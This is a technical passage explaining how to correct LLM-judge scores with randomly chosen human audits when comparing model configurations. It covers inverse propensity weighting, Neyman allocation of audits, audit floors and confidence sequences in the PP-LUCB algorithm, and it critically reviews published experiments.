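Using one audit rule for every arm can still distort their averages by different amounts, as a counterexample from Ao and colleagues shows. The judge scores of both arms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm audits every reply scored above 0.5 and, say, 10% of the rest. Arm 1's human score equals its judge score, so its mean is 0.5. Arm 2's human score is 1 when the judge score is 0.5 or less and one minus the judge score otherwise, so its mean is 0.625. The rule mostly selects arm 1's best replies and arm 2's worst for human review. The audited averages settle at about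 0.70 for arm 1 and 0.32 for arm 2, so arm 2 looks much worse even though its true mean is higher.

### Weighting each audit

A reply that had a 10% chance of an audit stands for ten similar replies, nine of which the expert never read. Inverse propensity weighting takes this into account by dividing each audited value by its audit probability. Applied to the residuals, it gives the estimator that Ao and colleagues use for each arm:

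$$\hat\theta_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[F_t + \frac{A_t}{\pi_t}\,(Y_t - F_t)\right]$$

Here $n$ is now the number of replies the judge has scored for the arm, $A_t$ is 1 if the expert audits reply $t$ and 0 if not, and $\pi_t$ is the recorded audit probability.

To see why this works, consider one reply. With probability $\pi$ the bracket equals $F + (Y-F)/\pi$, and with probability $1-\pi$ it equals $F$. Averaged over the audit draw, it is

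$$F + \pi \cdot \frac{Y-F}{\pi} = Y$$

So every bracket is right on average, including those for replies that the expert never sees.

For the arm with a true mean of 0.6, the judge's average is 0.5. The 450 audited replies with a judge score of 0 each have a residual of 0.2 and a weight of 1/0.9, so they contribute 100 in total. The 50 with a judge score of 1 each have a weight of 10 but contribute nothing because their residual is zero. Dividing 100 by the 1,000 scored replies gives a correction of 0.1, which is added to the judge's average to give an estimate of 0.6.

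The team could also ignore the judge and weight the human scores directly, which again gives (450 × 0.2/0.9 + 50 × 1.0/0.1)/1,000 = 0.6. But this estimate depends heavily on how many high-scoring replies happen to be audited, because one more or one fewer changes it by 0.01. Its standard error is 0.068, compared with 0.013 when the team weights the residuals. Weighting the residuals is almost as precise as having the expert score all 1,000 replies, since the judge is right about every reply it scores 1 and the expert reads nearly all the others.

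Zrnic and Candès (2024) proposed this estimator in *Active Statistical Inference* so that researchers could collect labels mainly where a model is uncertain. They show that it becomes prediction-powered inference when every case has the same audit probability. They also trace it to the augmented inverse propensity estimator, which statisticians developed for missing data. Human scores for unaudited cases are also missing data, but they are easier to handle than most because the team chose the probability that each would be missing.

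The bracket in the one-reply calculation averages to $Y$ however inaccurate the judge is, even if it scores at random or gives its best marks to the worst replies. A bad judge only makes the residuals larger and the estimate noisier. Simulations support this for significance tests as well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package that applies the correction to nine common tests. In about 3.68 million simulated trials with no real difference, the false positive rate stayed close to its intended level as judge bias, judge noise and the number of human labels varied.

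Ao and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased when the number of replies is fixed in advance. But a bandit stops sampling arms that start badly, so an arm with unlucky early replies may never get the extra replies that would have raised its average. Confidence sequences deal with this problem because they stay valid however long the algorithm keeps sampling.

### What the audits must satisfy

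The estimator works with any judge, but the recorded audit probabilities must be the real ones. If the algorithm requests audits with probability 0.10 but the expert completes only half of them, the real probability is 0.05 and the correction is half as large as it should be. The estimates for configurations A and B would then be 0.810 and 0.808, nearly a tie.

The team must also choose each audit by a random draw, with a probability based only on information available beforehand. Ao and colleagues require that, given the case, the arm, the judge score and the past record, whether an audit happens is independent of the human score. If a supervisor adds every reply that led to a complaint to the expert's queue, bad replies will reach the expert more often than the recorded probabilities imply, and the estimate will be too low. The team can still use complaints that arrive before the audit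 decision by recording them and raising the audit probability for those replies.

Every reply needs some chance of an audit, because weighting can't correct for a kind of reply that the expert never sees. The audit floor ensures this, but a very low floor makes the estimate volatile. With a floor of 0.05, one audited reply can count twenty times, and its bracket can take any value from −19 to 20, although real scores lie between 0 and 1. A single audit could then move an average over 1,000 replies by 0.02.

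Large weights are harmless where the judge is accurate, as in the example above, but harmful where it is confidently wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that selective labelling can produce very wide intervals when a model's uncertainty poorly predicts its errors. Zrnic and Candès protect against this by mixing their audit rule with a uniform one. In their experiments with sequential data, they use equal parts of each by default, so no case's audit rate falls below half the average.

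### Replacing the raw score with a prediction

The one-reply calculation works just as well with any other number in place of $F$, as long as the algorithm fixes that number before the audit draw. Call this number $m$, a prediction of the human score. With a constant audit probability $p$, the variance of the bracket is

$$s^2 + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) E\big[(Y-m)^2\big]$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the human scores. Dividing by the number of scored replies gives the variance of the estimate. The first term is luck in which cases the arm happened to receive, and it would remain even if the expert read everything. The second is the price of auditing only a share $p$ of the replies.

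A plain average of the same randomly chosen human scores has a variance of $s^2/p$ per scored reply, the same expression with $s^2$ in place of the expected squared error. So using a prediction lowers the variance when its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the human scores, and raises it when the error is larger.

A judge can fail this test even though it ranks replies well. Suppose the expert's scores stay close to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the judge uses the whole scale and has a standard deviation of 0.4. The two have the same mean and a correlation of 0.8. The mean squared error of the raw judge score is then

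$$0.1^2 + 0.4^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.106$$

whereas the variance of the human scores is only 0.01. With the raw score in the formula, the second term is more than ten times what it would be with no judge at all.

A constant offset in the judge's scores can also make the correction less accurate. Suppose a judge scores every reply 0.3 too low and the algorithm expects to audit 100 replies out of 1,000, but by chance audits 110. The weighted correction would then be 0.33 instead of 0.30. Averaging the residuals over the actual number of audits avoids this error when the audits are uniformly random, but not when their probabilities vary.

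Both problems disappear if the team replaces the raw score with a straight line, $m = a + \lambda F$. The best slope is $\lambda = r s / s_F$, where $r$ is the judge-human correlation and $s_F$ is the standard deviation of the judge scores, and the best intercept $a$ gives the predictions the same mean as the human scores. In the example the slope is 0.2, so the line treats a difference of 0.5 between two judge scores as a difference of 0.1 in quality. The mean squared error of the best line is $s^2(1-r^2)$, here 0.0036. Putting this into the variance gives

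$$s^2 + \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)s^2(1-r^2) = s^2\left(r^2 + \frac{1-r^2}{p}\right)$$

The judge affects the variance only through the correlation $r$, so its scale and average bias don't matter. If $r = 0$, the variance is $s^2/p$, the same as for human scores alone. If $r = 1$, it is $s^2$, as if the expert had read every reply. Even the judge in the two-world construction, whose scores alone could not reveal the better arm, becomes as good as a human once a few audits have determined the line.

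Dividing the formula by $s^2/p$ gives the variance relative to human scores alone, which is $1 - r^2(1-p)$. Because the correlation is squared, mediocre judges help much less than good ones. At an audit probability of 0.10, a correlation of 0.9 removes 73% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.5 removes about 22%.

Ji and colleagues arrive at the same split for arms with normally distributed rewards. Their method fits a line through the replies that have both scores, with the judge score on the horizontal axis. The estimate is the line's height at the average judge score of all replies, including those that only the judge has scored. If the replies with both scores happened to be easy ones, their judge scores will be above that average, and the line lowers the estimate accordingly.

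### Tuning the weight on the judge

The original form of prediction-powered inference used the raw predictions, so a poor predictor could make the intervals wider than those from the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this by estimating the weight $\lambda$ on the predictions from the data. The method ignores the predictions when $\lambda$ is zero and matches the original when $\lambda$ is one.

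They tested it on simulated outcomes with a variance of 1, and made the predictions by adding noise to the true outcomes. There were 10,000 cases without labels. If that number is treated as unlimited, the formulas above give these variances, relative to labels alone:

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Correlation | Raw prediction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
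| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

The simulations followed this pattern. The tuned method matched the raw one when noise was low, clearly beat both the raw method and labels alone when noise was moderate, and performed much like labels alone when noise was high. The pattern also held in real data on Amazon deforestation, which had only 1,596 cases. When most cases had labels, few were left to average the predictions over, and the raw method did worse than labels alone. The tuned method did better than either.

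The best prediction is the average human score among replies with the same judge score. This average may follow a curve rather than a straight line, for instance if the judge separates bad replies from mediocre ones but gives everything decent a 0.9. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the options and recommend estimating the average directly. For yes-or-no scores, a line is enough because it can pass through any two points. The prediction in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* also uses the case itself and several judges, with weights learned from past audits. A support team could use different lines for refund requests and technical faults if the judge is harsher on one of them.

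Chen and colleagues also examine an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the audits to estimate how often the judge passes real successes, $q_1$, and how often it fails real failures, $q_0$, and then works backwards from the judged success rate $P$:

$$\theta = \frac{P + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For configuration B this is (0.856 + 0.6 − 1)/0.6 = 0.76, which is correct. But the division magnifies errors in the estimated rates, and the formula fails as the judge's verdicts approach random guessing. With 300 audits and unlimited judge calls, the formula's standard error for B would be 0.023, only slightly below the 0.025 from human scores alone. Adding the mean residual instead gives 0.017. Chen and colleagues prove that the residual method always has the smaller variance in large samples. *How to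 Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the older correction but reports that it beats human-only evaluation only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true success rate.

### Fitting the prediction on very few audits

The team has to learn the line from the same scarce audits it uses for the correction. If it fits a flexible model to a set of audited replies and then measures the residuals on those replies, the residuals will understate the model's errors on other replies. Setting aside some audits for fitting avoids this but leaves fewer for the correction. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Zrnic and Candès instead divide the labelled cases into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others, which gives more precise results than setting some cases aside.

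Bandits have a simpler option because their data arrive in order. The algorithm can predict each new reply with a line fitted only to earlier audits. Zrnic and Candès show, as do Ao and colleagues, that the estimate remains valid even if the line changes after every audit, because each bracket still has the right average given everything that came before it.

A line fitted to only a few human scores may be a poor one, however. In Ji and colleagues' model, estimating the slope from $n$ human scores inflates the variance left unexplained by the judge by a factor of about $1 + 1/(n-3)$ on average. With a large stock of judge scores, the correction therefore beats a plain average of the human scores only if $r^2$ is greater than $1/(n-2)$. The correlation must exceed 0.35 with 10 human scores, but only 0.10 with 100. The guarantee that tuning never does worse than labels alone holds only for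 large samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered inference sometimes loses to classical methods when labels are very scarce. For this reason, evalstats does not report judge-based statistics with fewer than 15 labelled items. A bandit with many arms can easily have fewer than 15 audits per arm in its early rounds, and until it has more, it may do better to rely on the human scores alone or give the judge a small fixed weight.

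## Which outputs should be sent to a human?

The weighted correction is right on average for any audit probabilities, as long as none is zero and the algorithm records them. A team can therefore choose the probabilities purely to make its estimates more precise. If the expert can read 10% of an arm's replies, the simplest plan is to give every reply a 10% chance of being audited, but this uses as much of the expert's time on replies the judge scores almost perfectly as on replies the judge often gets wrong.

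### The best rule for one arm

Suppose the team sorts an arm's replies into segments using only what it knows before an audit, such as the kind of request and the judge score. Segment $j$ holds a share $w_j$ of the replies, has a mean squared residual $g_j$ and gets an audit probability $\pi_j$. The variance of the estimate, per scored reply, is then

$$s^2 + \sum_j w_j\left(\frac{1}{\pi_j} - 1\right) g_j$$

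where $s^2$ is the variance of the human scores, as before. The only part the team can influence is the sum of $w_j g_j/\pi_j$, and the average audit rate $\sum_j w_j \pi_j$ has to equal some fixed $\rho$.

One extra audit in segment $j$ lowers that sum in proportion to $g_j/\pi_j^2$. If this figure is higher in one segment than in another, moving an audit from the lower to the higher improves the estimate at no cost. At the best allocation it is the same everywhere, so $\pi_j$ must be proportional to $\sqrt{g_j}$, the root mean squared residual:

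$$\pi_j = \rho\,\frac{\sqrt{g_j}}{\sum_i w_i \sqrt{g_i}}$$

If this gives a probability above 1 or below the audit floor, the algorithm sets it to that limit and rescales the other probabilities to keep the average at $\rho$.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on dividing a survey sample among groups. Ao and colleagues derive it for probabilities that can vary freely with the case and the judge score, and credit Zrnic and Candès with the version for selective labelling.

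Take two segments of equal size with mean squared residuals of 0.25 and 0.05, and an average audit rate of 10%.

| | Larger errors | Smaller errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared residual | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Root mean squared residual | 0.50 | 0.22 | |
| Uniform audit probability | 10% | 10% | |
| Its part of the variance | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Neyman audit probability | 13.8% | 6.2% | |
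| Its part of the variance | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.31 |

The squared residuals differ by a factor of five, but the probabilities differ only by the square root of that, 2.24. If the residuals average zero, the variance of the correction falls by about 13%, so the team could get the same precision by auditing 8.7% of replies instead of 10%.

That gain is modest for a fairly large difference between segments. The gain is much bigger when the judge's errors are concentrated in a small, recognisable group. If 9% of replies contain nearly all the judge's errors, the team can audit all of those replies and 1% of the rest, for an average rate of about 10%. Ao and colleagues show that in the limit of such cases, uniform auditing makes the sum larger by a factor of $1/\rho$, which is ten here.

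Sometimes the replies worth auditing are the ones that look good. In the earlier example, configuration B's judge passes every real success and 40% of failures, so all of its errors are among the 85.6% of replies that it passes. A team that audited low scores to look for failures would learn nothing new about the judge. With an average audit rate of 10% and a floor of 1%, Neyman allocation audits 11.5% of the passed replies and 1% of the others, and the saving is again about 13%.

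If some replies take the expert longer to read, the budget can limit total time instead of the number of audits. The same derivation then gives an audit probability proportional to $\sqrt{g_j/c_j}$, where $c_j$ is the time an audit takes in segment $j$. A transcript that takes four times as long to read as another with the same expected squared residual should get half the audit probability.

The rule uses the mean squared residual, not the variance of the residual, so a constant bias in the raw judge score also raises a segment's audit rate. If the judge scores one segment 0.3 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the root mean squared residual is 0.32. A fitted prediction removes the 0.3 bias and leaves only the 0.1 scatter, so the segment needs less than a third of the weight. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*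 uses a fitted prediction partly for this reason, and bases its audit probabilities on the estimated standard deviation of the human score among similar cases. The expert then reads more of the replies whose human scores are hard to predict even after correcting for the judge's biases.

### Learning the rule from the audits

The mean squared residuals aren't known beforehand, so Ao and colleagues' algorithm estimates them from past audits. It sorts replies into a limited number of bins by case and judge score, and averages the squared residuals of the audited replies in each bin. It sets each new audit probability in proportion to the square root of that average, then rescales the probabilities so that their average over a recent window matches the target.

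A badly learned rule does not bias the estimates, but it can make them much less precise. Suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of the replies in a bin. About 35% of the time, the first ten audits there will find no error, so the estimated residual will be zero. The algorithm will then cut the bin's audit rate to the floor. If the floor is 1%, another 1,000 replies will go through the bin, on average, before an audit finds an error. Overestimates do less harm because they lead the algorithm to audit the bin more often, which soon corrects the estimate.

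In the two-segment example, an algorithm that learned the segments backwards would audit 6.2% of the replies with larger errors and 13.8% of the others. The sum would rise from 1.50 to 2.20, which is 47% worse than uniform auditing, whereas the right allocation is only 13% better. This is a good reason to be cautious early on. If the algorithm has learned correctly, mixing its rule equally with a uniform one, as Zrnic and Candès do by default, gives audit rates of 11.9% and 8.1% and still lowers the sum by 9% compared with uniform auditing. If it has learned the segments backwards, the mixture raises the sum by 17% instead of 47%.

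Another precaution is to delay adapting until there are enough human labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* audits uniformly until it has at least 30, but it estimates only a single average. A team with five configurations, three kinds of request and three bands of judge score would have 45 bins, and 500 audits would give each about 11 labels. The team would probably do better to begin with two or three bins per configuration and split them later.

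### Choosing the audit floor

Neyman allocation would assign no audits to a segment where the judge seemed perfect. The audit floor prevents this, but choosing its level involves a trade-off.

Suppose there is no minimum audit rate, technical faults make up 20% of requests, and the judge scores configuration A's replies to them 0.3 too low but scores B's correctly. If the algorithm stops auditing these replies because the first few looked fine, its estimate for A will be 0.06 too low, however many other replies the expert reads. A's true advantage is only 0.04, so the team will choose B. Ao and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum rate within every segment, not just overall, because the overall rate can be adequate even when nobody checks one of the segments.

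A very low floor is not much better than none. In a segment of 2,000 replies where the judge is wrong about 10%, a 2% floor means the expert reads about 40 replies and will almost certainly find an error. With a 0.2% floor, the expert reads about four and finds no errors two times out of three. An error that is found has a weight of 500, which can move an average over 10,000 replies by 0.05, so the estimate from any one run is likely to be either slightly or very wrong.

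A higher floor avoids this by using more of the expert's time where the judge is reliable. If the floor equals the average audit rate, the team audits uniformly. In the two-segment example, any floor up to 6.2% leaves the best allocation unchanged.

The floor also affects how soon an algorithm can stop. The confidence sequences that Ao and colleagues prove valid must allow for the largest weight the floor permits, so the part of their width that comes from the residuals is inversely proportional to the floor. Halving the floor doubles that part and roughly quadruples the number of replies needed. Auditing more often than the floor requires does not narrow these intervals, even if the algorithm never uses its lowest probability. A team that wants this guarantee therefore has a strong reason to keep the floor high.

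### Why not audit where the judge is unsure?

Many teams would start with the simpler rule of sending the expert the cases where the judge reports low confidence. This works if the judge is less confident on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. For yes-or-no scores, the squared residual is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the mean squared residual is the error rate. If the judge reported its error rate accurately, the team would have everything it needs for Neyman allocation.

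Auditing mostly the replies that the judge is unsure about can make the correction less precise, because many of the judge's errors may be in its confident verdicts. Suppose the judge reports low confidence on 2,000 of 10,000 replies and high confidence on the other 8,000. It is wrong about 20% of the low-confidence replies and 10% of the high-confidence ones. Its confidence is informative, but two thirds of its errors (800 of 1,200) are in the high-confidence group. At an average audit rate of 10%, Neyman allocation would audit 13.1% of the low-confidence replies and 9.2% of the high-confidence ones, which is close to uniform. Auditing 42% and 2% instead would also average 10%, but the correction would have about 3.4 times the variance it has under uniform auditing.

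If the team never audited confident verdicts, and those 800 errors were all failures that the judge passed, the estimated success rate would stay 0.08 too high. A second judge might not flag these cases either, since judges often make the same confident errors.

The judge's confidence can still help define the bins. The audits measure how often the judge is wrong at each level of confidence, and the algorithm shifts human queries between bins only as far as the residuals justify.

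### What the experiments found

Ao and colleagues tested Neyman allocation in the March 2026 version of their paper. In the main simulation, four arms had success rates of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the algorithm had to find the best one with an error probability of at most 5%. A judge call cost 1 unit and an audit cost 20. Using the same method for choosing arms, the average cost over 20 runs was 1,552 with uniform auditing and 809 with Neyman allocation, a saving of 48%. The savings were similar when the gap between the best two arms was 0.15 or 0.20. A version given the true residual sizes did about 20% better than the one that learned them, which Ao and colleagues attribute to noisy early estimates.

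The saving is large partly because the simulated judge was unusually easy to audit. Its score was the human score, which was 0 or 1, plus 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, with the result cut off at 0 and 1. About three quarters of successes therefore got a judge score of exactly 1 and had no residual. The size of the residual could nearly always be inferred from the judge score, which is unlikely to be true of real judges.

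The added bias of 0.1 was also the same for every arm, so the judge's averages alone would have ranked the four arms correctly. The experiment therefore does not test the harder case, where the judge favours a worse arm.

The stopping rule in these runs must have used narrower intervals than those in the paper's theorem. A run that costs 1,552 units can contain at most 1,552 judged replies. Even if they all came from one arm, the residual part of the theorem's intervals would extend more than 1 to either side with a floor of 10%, and further with a lower floor. No algorithm could separate scores between 0 and 1 with intervals that wide. The figures are therefore evidence about how to allocate audits, but not about the cost of the procedure that Ao and colleagues prove correct.

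Another simulation used the two segments from the worked example, with residual variances of 0.25 and 0.05. Compared with uniform auditing at the same average rate, Neyman allocation saved 21.2% of the cost when the algorithm knew the variances, but only 7.8% when it had to learn them. The learned rule shifted audits toward the higher-variance segment, but slowly at first. The 21.2% saving is larger than expected, since a 13% lower variance should save at most about 13% of the replies. Most of the simulations averaged only 20 to 30 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. For a team with a new judge, a saving of around 7.8% seems more realistic.

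In a third comparison, adaptive auditing cost about 10% less than a fixed rate. None of these experiments tested auditing based on the judge's confidence. One rule in the main simulation is called "Uncertainty Weighted", but it responds to uncertainty about which arm is best.

With real models, the result was the opposite. The two arms were DeepSeek-V3.2, which got every benchmark item right, and GPT-5 nano, which got about 7% right. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge. Each audit rule found the better model in all 20 of its runs.

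| Audit rule | Average replies before stopping | Share audited | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% | 183 | 10.3% | 560 |
| Fixed 30% | 93 | 32.7% | 700 |
| Neyman | 97 | 39.7% | 870 |

These costs assume the same prices of 1 and 20. Neyman allocation was the most expensive because it audited heavily at the start, and the runs ended before its audit rate could settle. The comparison is not quite fair, since the three rules audited different shares of the replies and the arms were so far apart that almost any method would have worked. But it shows that an adaptive rule can overspend in a short experiment.

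*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* has more encouraging results from real data. On Chatbot Arena votes, its method needed about 870 human labels to narrow its interval to a width of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competing method. The two methods also differ in how they combine the labels with the judges' scores, so the audit rule may account for only some of the 21% reduction.

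### Precise estimates are not always the goal

Neyman allocation makes the estimate for one arm as precise as possible, but it isn't always the cheapest way to find the best arm. Ao and colleagues make this distinction in the November 2026 version of their paper, where Neyman allocation is optional. In their constructed example, the cheapest way to identify the best arm is to audit more often in the segment with the smaller residuals, because human scores there do more to rule out that the other arm is better.

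They also found a large difference in practice, using human preferences between the answers of six older models on MT-Bench. The task was to find a model whose average preference score was within 0.05 of the best, with a human judgment costing 1 unit and a judge score 0.01. Neyman allocation cost 1,539 units on average. A rule that ignored the judge and requested the human judgment most likely to narrow an undecided comparison cost 1,133, or 1,098 when it could also use the judge's scores. The judge was therefore slightly useful, and Neyman allocation did worse because it made some estimates more precise after they had stopped affecting the choice.

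An algorithm can avoid some of this waste by dropping arms that are clearly worse and using Neyman allocation only within the arms still in contention. If one human label can score several configurations' answers to the same request, the algorithm can also concentrate human labels on requests where the configurations disagree.

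## How can one identify the best arm and know when to stop?

Most teams watch the estimates as they come in and want to stop once one arm is clearly ahead. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unreliable for this because its 5% error rate holds only at a sample size chosen in advance. If a team recomputes the interval after every batch, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses the true value rises above 5%.

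Suppose the team is comparing two equally good configurations. After each batch of replies, it computes a 95% interval for the difference between them and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero. With a single check, the team declares a false winner 5% of the time. This rises to about 19% with 10 evenly spaced checks and about 37% with 100. If the team keeps collecting replies and checking indefinitely, it is certain to declare a false winner eventually. Larger batches do not help, because the interval shrinks at the same rate as the random error in the estimate.

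### Intervals that stay valid at every check

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that all of them contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. The team can check the interval after every reply, stop for any reason, or continue past a planned stopping point, and the 95% guarantee still holds.

One way to build a confidence sequence starts with an imaginary gambler. Take scores between 0 and 1, let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ scores minus $n$ times their true mean, and let $v = n/4$, which is the largest variance that such a sum can have. For any fixed number $\lambda$, consider a gambler with wealth

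$$\exp\left(\lambda S_n - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 v\right)$$

The gambler starts with wealth 1 and cannot expect to gain from any further score. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. If $S_n$ reaches a level $a$ while $v$ is at most $U$, the gambler with $\lambda = a/U$ has wealth of at least $\exp(a^2/2U)$, so the probability of this ever happening is at most $\exp(-a^2/2U)$.

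This bound covers only a limited stretch of time. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues cover the rest by dividing time into blocks, with $v$ doubling from the end of one block to the end of the next. Block $j$ ends at $U_j = 2^j$ and gets a share $w_j = 6/(\pi^2(j+1)^2)$ of the permitted error probability $\alpha$. The first block gets 61% of it, the second 15% and the third 7%, and all the shares add up to 1. Within block $j$, the sum stays between plus and minus

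$$\psi(v;\alpha) = \sqrt{2U_j \log\frac{2}{\alpha w_j}}$$

except with probability $\alpha w_j$. Dividing by $n$ gives the half-width of the interval for the mean.

After 1,000 scores with $\alpha$ = 5%, the half-width is 0.066, compared with 0.031 for an ordinary interval with the same worst-case variance. Being able to stop at any time therefore makes the interval about twice as wide, and the team would need four to five times as many scores for the same precision.

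### PP-LUCB, step by step

Ao and colleagues use these intervals in an algorithm called PP-LUCB, short for "Prediction-Powered Lower and Upper Confidence Bound". It gives every arm two confidence sequences, one for the average judge score and one for the average residual. If the judge has scored $n$ of an arm's replies, there are $K$ arms and the audit floor is $p$, the half-widths are

$$w_F = \frac{\psi(n/4;\ \delta/2K)}{n}, \qquad w_R = \frac{\psi(n/p^2;\ \delta/2K)}{n}$$

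where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of naming the wrong arm. With four arms and $\delta$ = 5%, each of the eight sequences can fail with probability 0.625%. The arm's interval extends $w_F + w_R$ to either side of the corrected estimate, which is the judge's average plus the weighted average residual.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. It scores one reply from every arm and audits each with probability $p$.
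2. It computes every arm's estimate and interval. The leader is the arm with the highest estimate, and the challenger is whichever other arm has the highest upper bound.
3. If the leader's lower bound is above the challenger's upper bound, it stops and names the leader.
4. Otherwise, it runs each of the two arms on a new case, collects the judge scores and draws at random whether to audit each reply, with a recorded probability between $p$ and 1.
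5. It updates the averages and returns to step 2.

The challenger does not always have the second-highest estimate. Suppose the leader's interval runs from 0.78 to 0.86, configuration B's from 0.74 to 0.80 and configuration C's from 0.58 to 0.88. B has a higher estimate than C, 0.77 against 0.73, but C could still be the best arm because its interval extends to 0.88, so the algorithm samples C next.

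The November version also samples every arm in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. These extra samples become rare, but they ensure that no arm's interval stays wide forever. If one arm is better than all the others, the algorithm will eventually stop.

The proof that it names the right arm is short. Let $L_k$ and $U_k$ be the lower and upper bounds for arm $k$, and let $\theta_k$ be its true mean human score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its arm's true mean at every moment of the run. If the algorithm stops in such a run with leader $a$, then for every other arm $k$

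$$\theta_a \ge L_a > U_k \ge \theta_k$$

so the leader is the best arm. Nothing in this argument depends on how the algorithm chose the arms or the audit probabilities, provided that it respected the floor and drew the audits at random. A team can therefore change the audit rule halfway through a run without losing the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only runs that end through step 3. If the money runs out first and the team picks the current leader, the 5% limit does not apply.

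### What the guarantee costs

Because of the residual interval, this version of PP-LUCB needs a very large number of audits. With a floor of 0.1, an audited residual can be weighted by as much as ten, so its weighted value can be anywhere from −10 to 10. The largest possible variance in that range is 100, and $w_R$ is set for that variance however good the judge is.

Ao and colleagues' main simulation has four arms with true means of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With $\delta$ = 5% and a floor of 0.1, an arm's interval after 1,000 judged replies would extend about 1.85 to either side, on a scale from 0 to 1. Separating the best two arms, whose means differ by 0.1, requires a half-width of about 0.05. That takes roughly a million replies from each of the two with the March version's formula, and about 1.25 million with the November version's.

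A million replies would cost $10,000 to judge. At an audit rate of 10%, the expert would also have to read 100,000 of them, for another $20,000. If the expert graded everything instead, the same kind of confidence sequence, with a variance allowance of 1/4, would need about 2,000 human scores from each of the two arms, at $400 per arm. The version with the proved guarantee is therefore about 75 times as expensive as not using a judge.

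Changing the floor does not solve the problem. With a floor of 0.5, about 55,000 replies per arm would be enough, but the expert would have to read at least half of them. Ao and colleagues also describe a single confidence sequence for the whole corrected score, which lies between −9 and 10 when the floor is 0.1. Using this sequence reduces the number of replies needed by about a fifth.

The intervals are this wide because they allow for far more variance than there is. For configuration B, where the judge and expert disagree on 9.6% of replies, a weighted residual at a 10% audit rate has a variance of about 0.95, less than a hundredth of what the intervals allow for. The whole corrected score has a variance of about 1.05. If the intervals were based on this variance, detecting a gap of 0.1 would take roughly 9,000 replies and 900 audits per arm, plus the extra data needed to estimate the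 variance. Using human scores alone, with intervals built the same way, would take about 1,400 human scores per arm. The judge would then save the expert more than a third of the work, which is worthwhile but much less than one might expect from the 10% audit rate.

### The March experiments used something else

The main simulation in the March version and the comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5 nano both stopped sooner than these intervals would allow. When the runs with 10% auditing stopped, after about 90 replies per arm, the published formula would still have given a half-width of more than 4. Ao and colleagues give no other formula in the main text or appendices, but they note that bounds that adapt to the variance would be tighter, so their code may have used such bounds.

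These runs still provide some evidence about how often the estimates pick the right arm, but they don't support the 5% guarantee, because nobody can tell whether the intervals used to decide when to stop had that guarantee.

The coverage test has a different limitation. Ao and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of coin flips with a true mean of 0.5 and checked whether the confidence sequence ever excluded that mean.

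| Permitted error | Required coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 96.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 90.2% |

The intervals passed easily, but the simulation had no judge, audits or weights. It therefore tested only the formula for an ordinary average, not the residual part, which accounts for most of the width in PP-LUCB. The experiment with the two real models included audits, and the intervals contained the true means throughout all 20 runs without delays. Twenty runs are too few to establish 90% coverage, though, since intervals with exactly 90% coverage would pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

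### Three case studies

Ao and colleagues also tested the algorithm on three tasks closer to real service design. The results ranged from perfect to poor, depending mostly on how far apart the arms were.

In the first task, each configuration assigned customer support tickets to one of five priority levels. The tickets came from a pool of 5,000 that support agents had already labelled by priority. The arms were GPT-5 nano with a short prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 with a prompt asking for a detailed analysis, and GPT-5.2 with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The algorithm had at most 200 steps and audited 10% of its evaluations. It correctly picked GPT-5 nano in all 40 runs.

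This was an easy test. All three configurations had an accuracy of about 0.85, and their scores differed because the scoring formula subtracted half a point for every 300 tokens of output. GPT-5 nano scored 0.852, GPT-5.2 scored 0.682 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.284. The judge rated only the predicted priority, so only the audits reflected the length penalty, which a team could calculate from the token counts. The judge's prompt also contained the correct priority, which a team running a real service would rarely have for every ticket and which would make the judge unnecessary.

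One of the scores is also hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3.2 could write at most 200 tokens, which would lower its score by at most 0.33. With an accuracy of 0.85, it should have scored at least 0.52, not 0.284.

The abstract reports that the algorithm reduced audit costs by 90% on this task. That figure comes from the audit rate, which Ao and colleagues set to 10% before the runs. It compares the cost of the audits with the cost of auditing all the same replies, but a team that audited every reply would have needed fewer replies. In their experiment with the two real models, raising the audit rate from about 10% to 33% increased the number of audits only from about 19 to 30, because the runs stopped after about half as many replies. To measure the actual saving, they would have to run the ticket task with every reply audited and count the human labels needed to reach the same accuracy.

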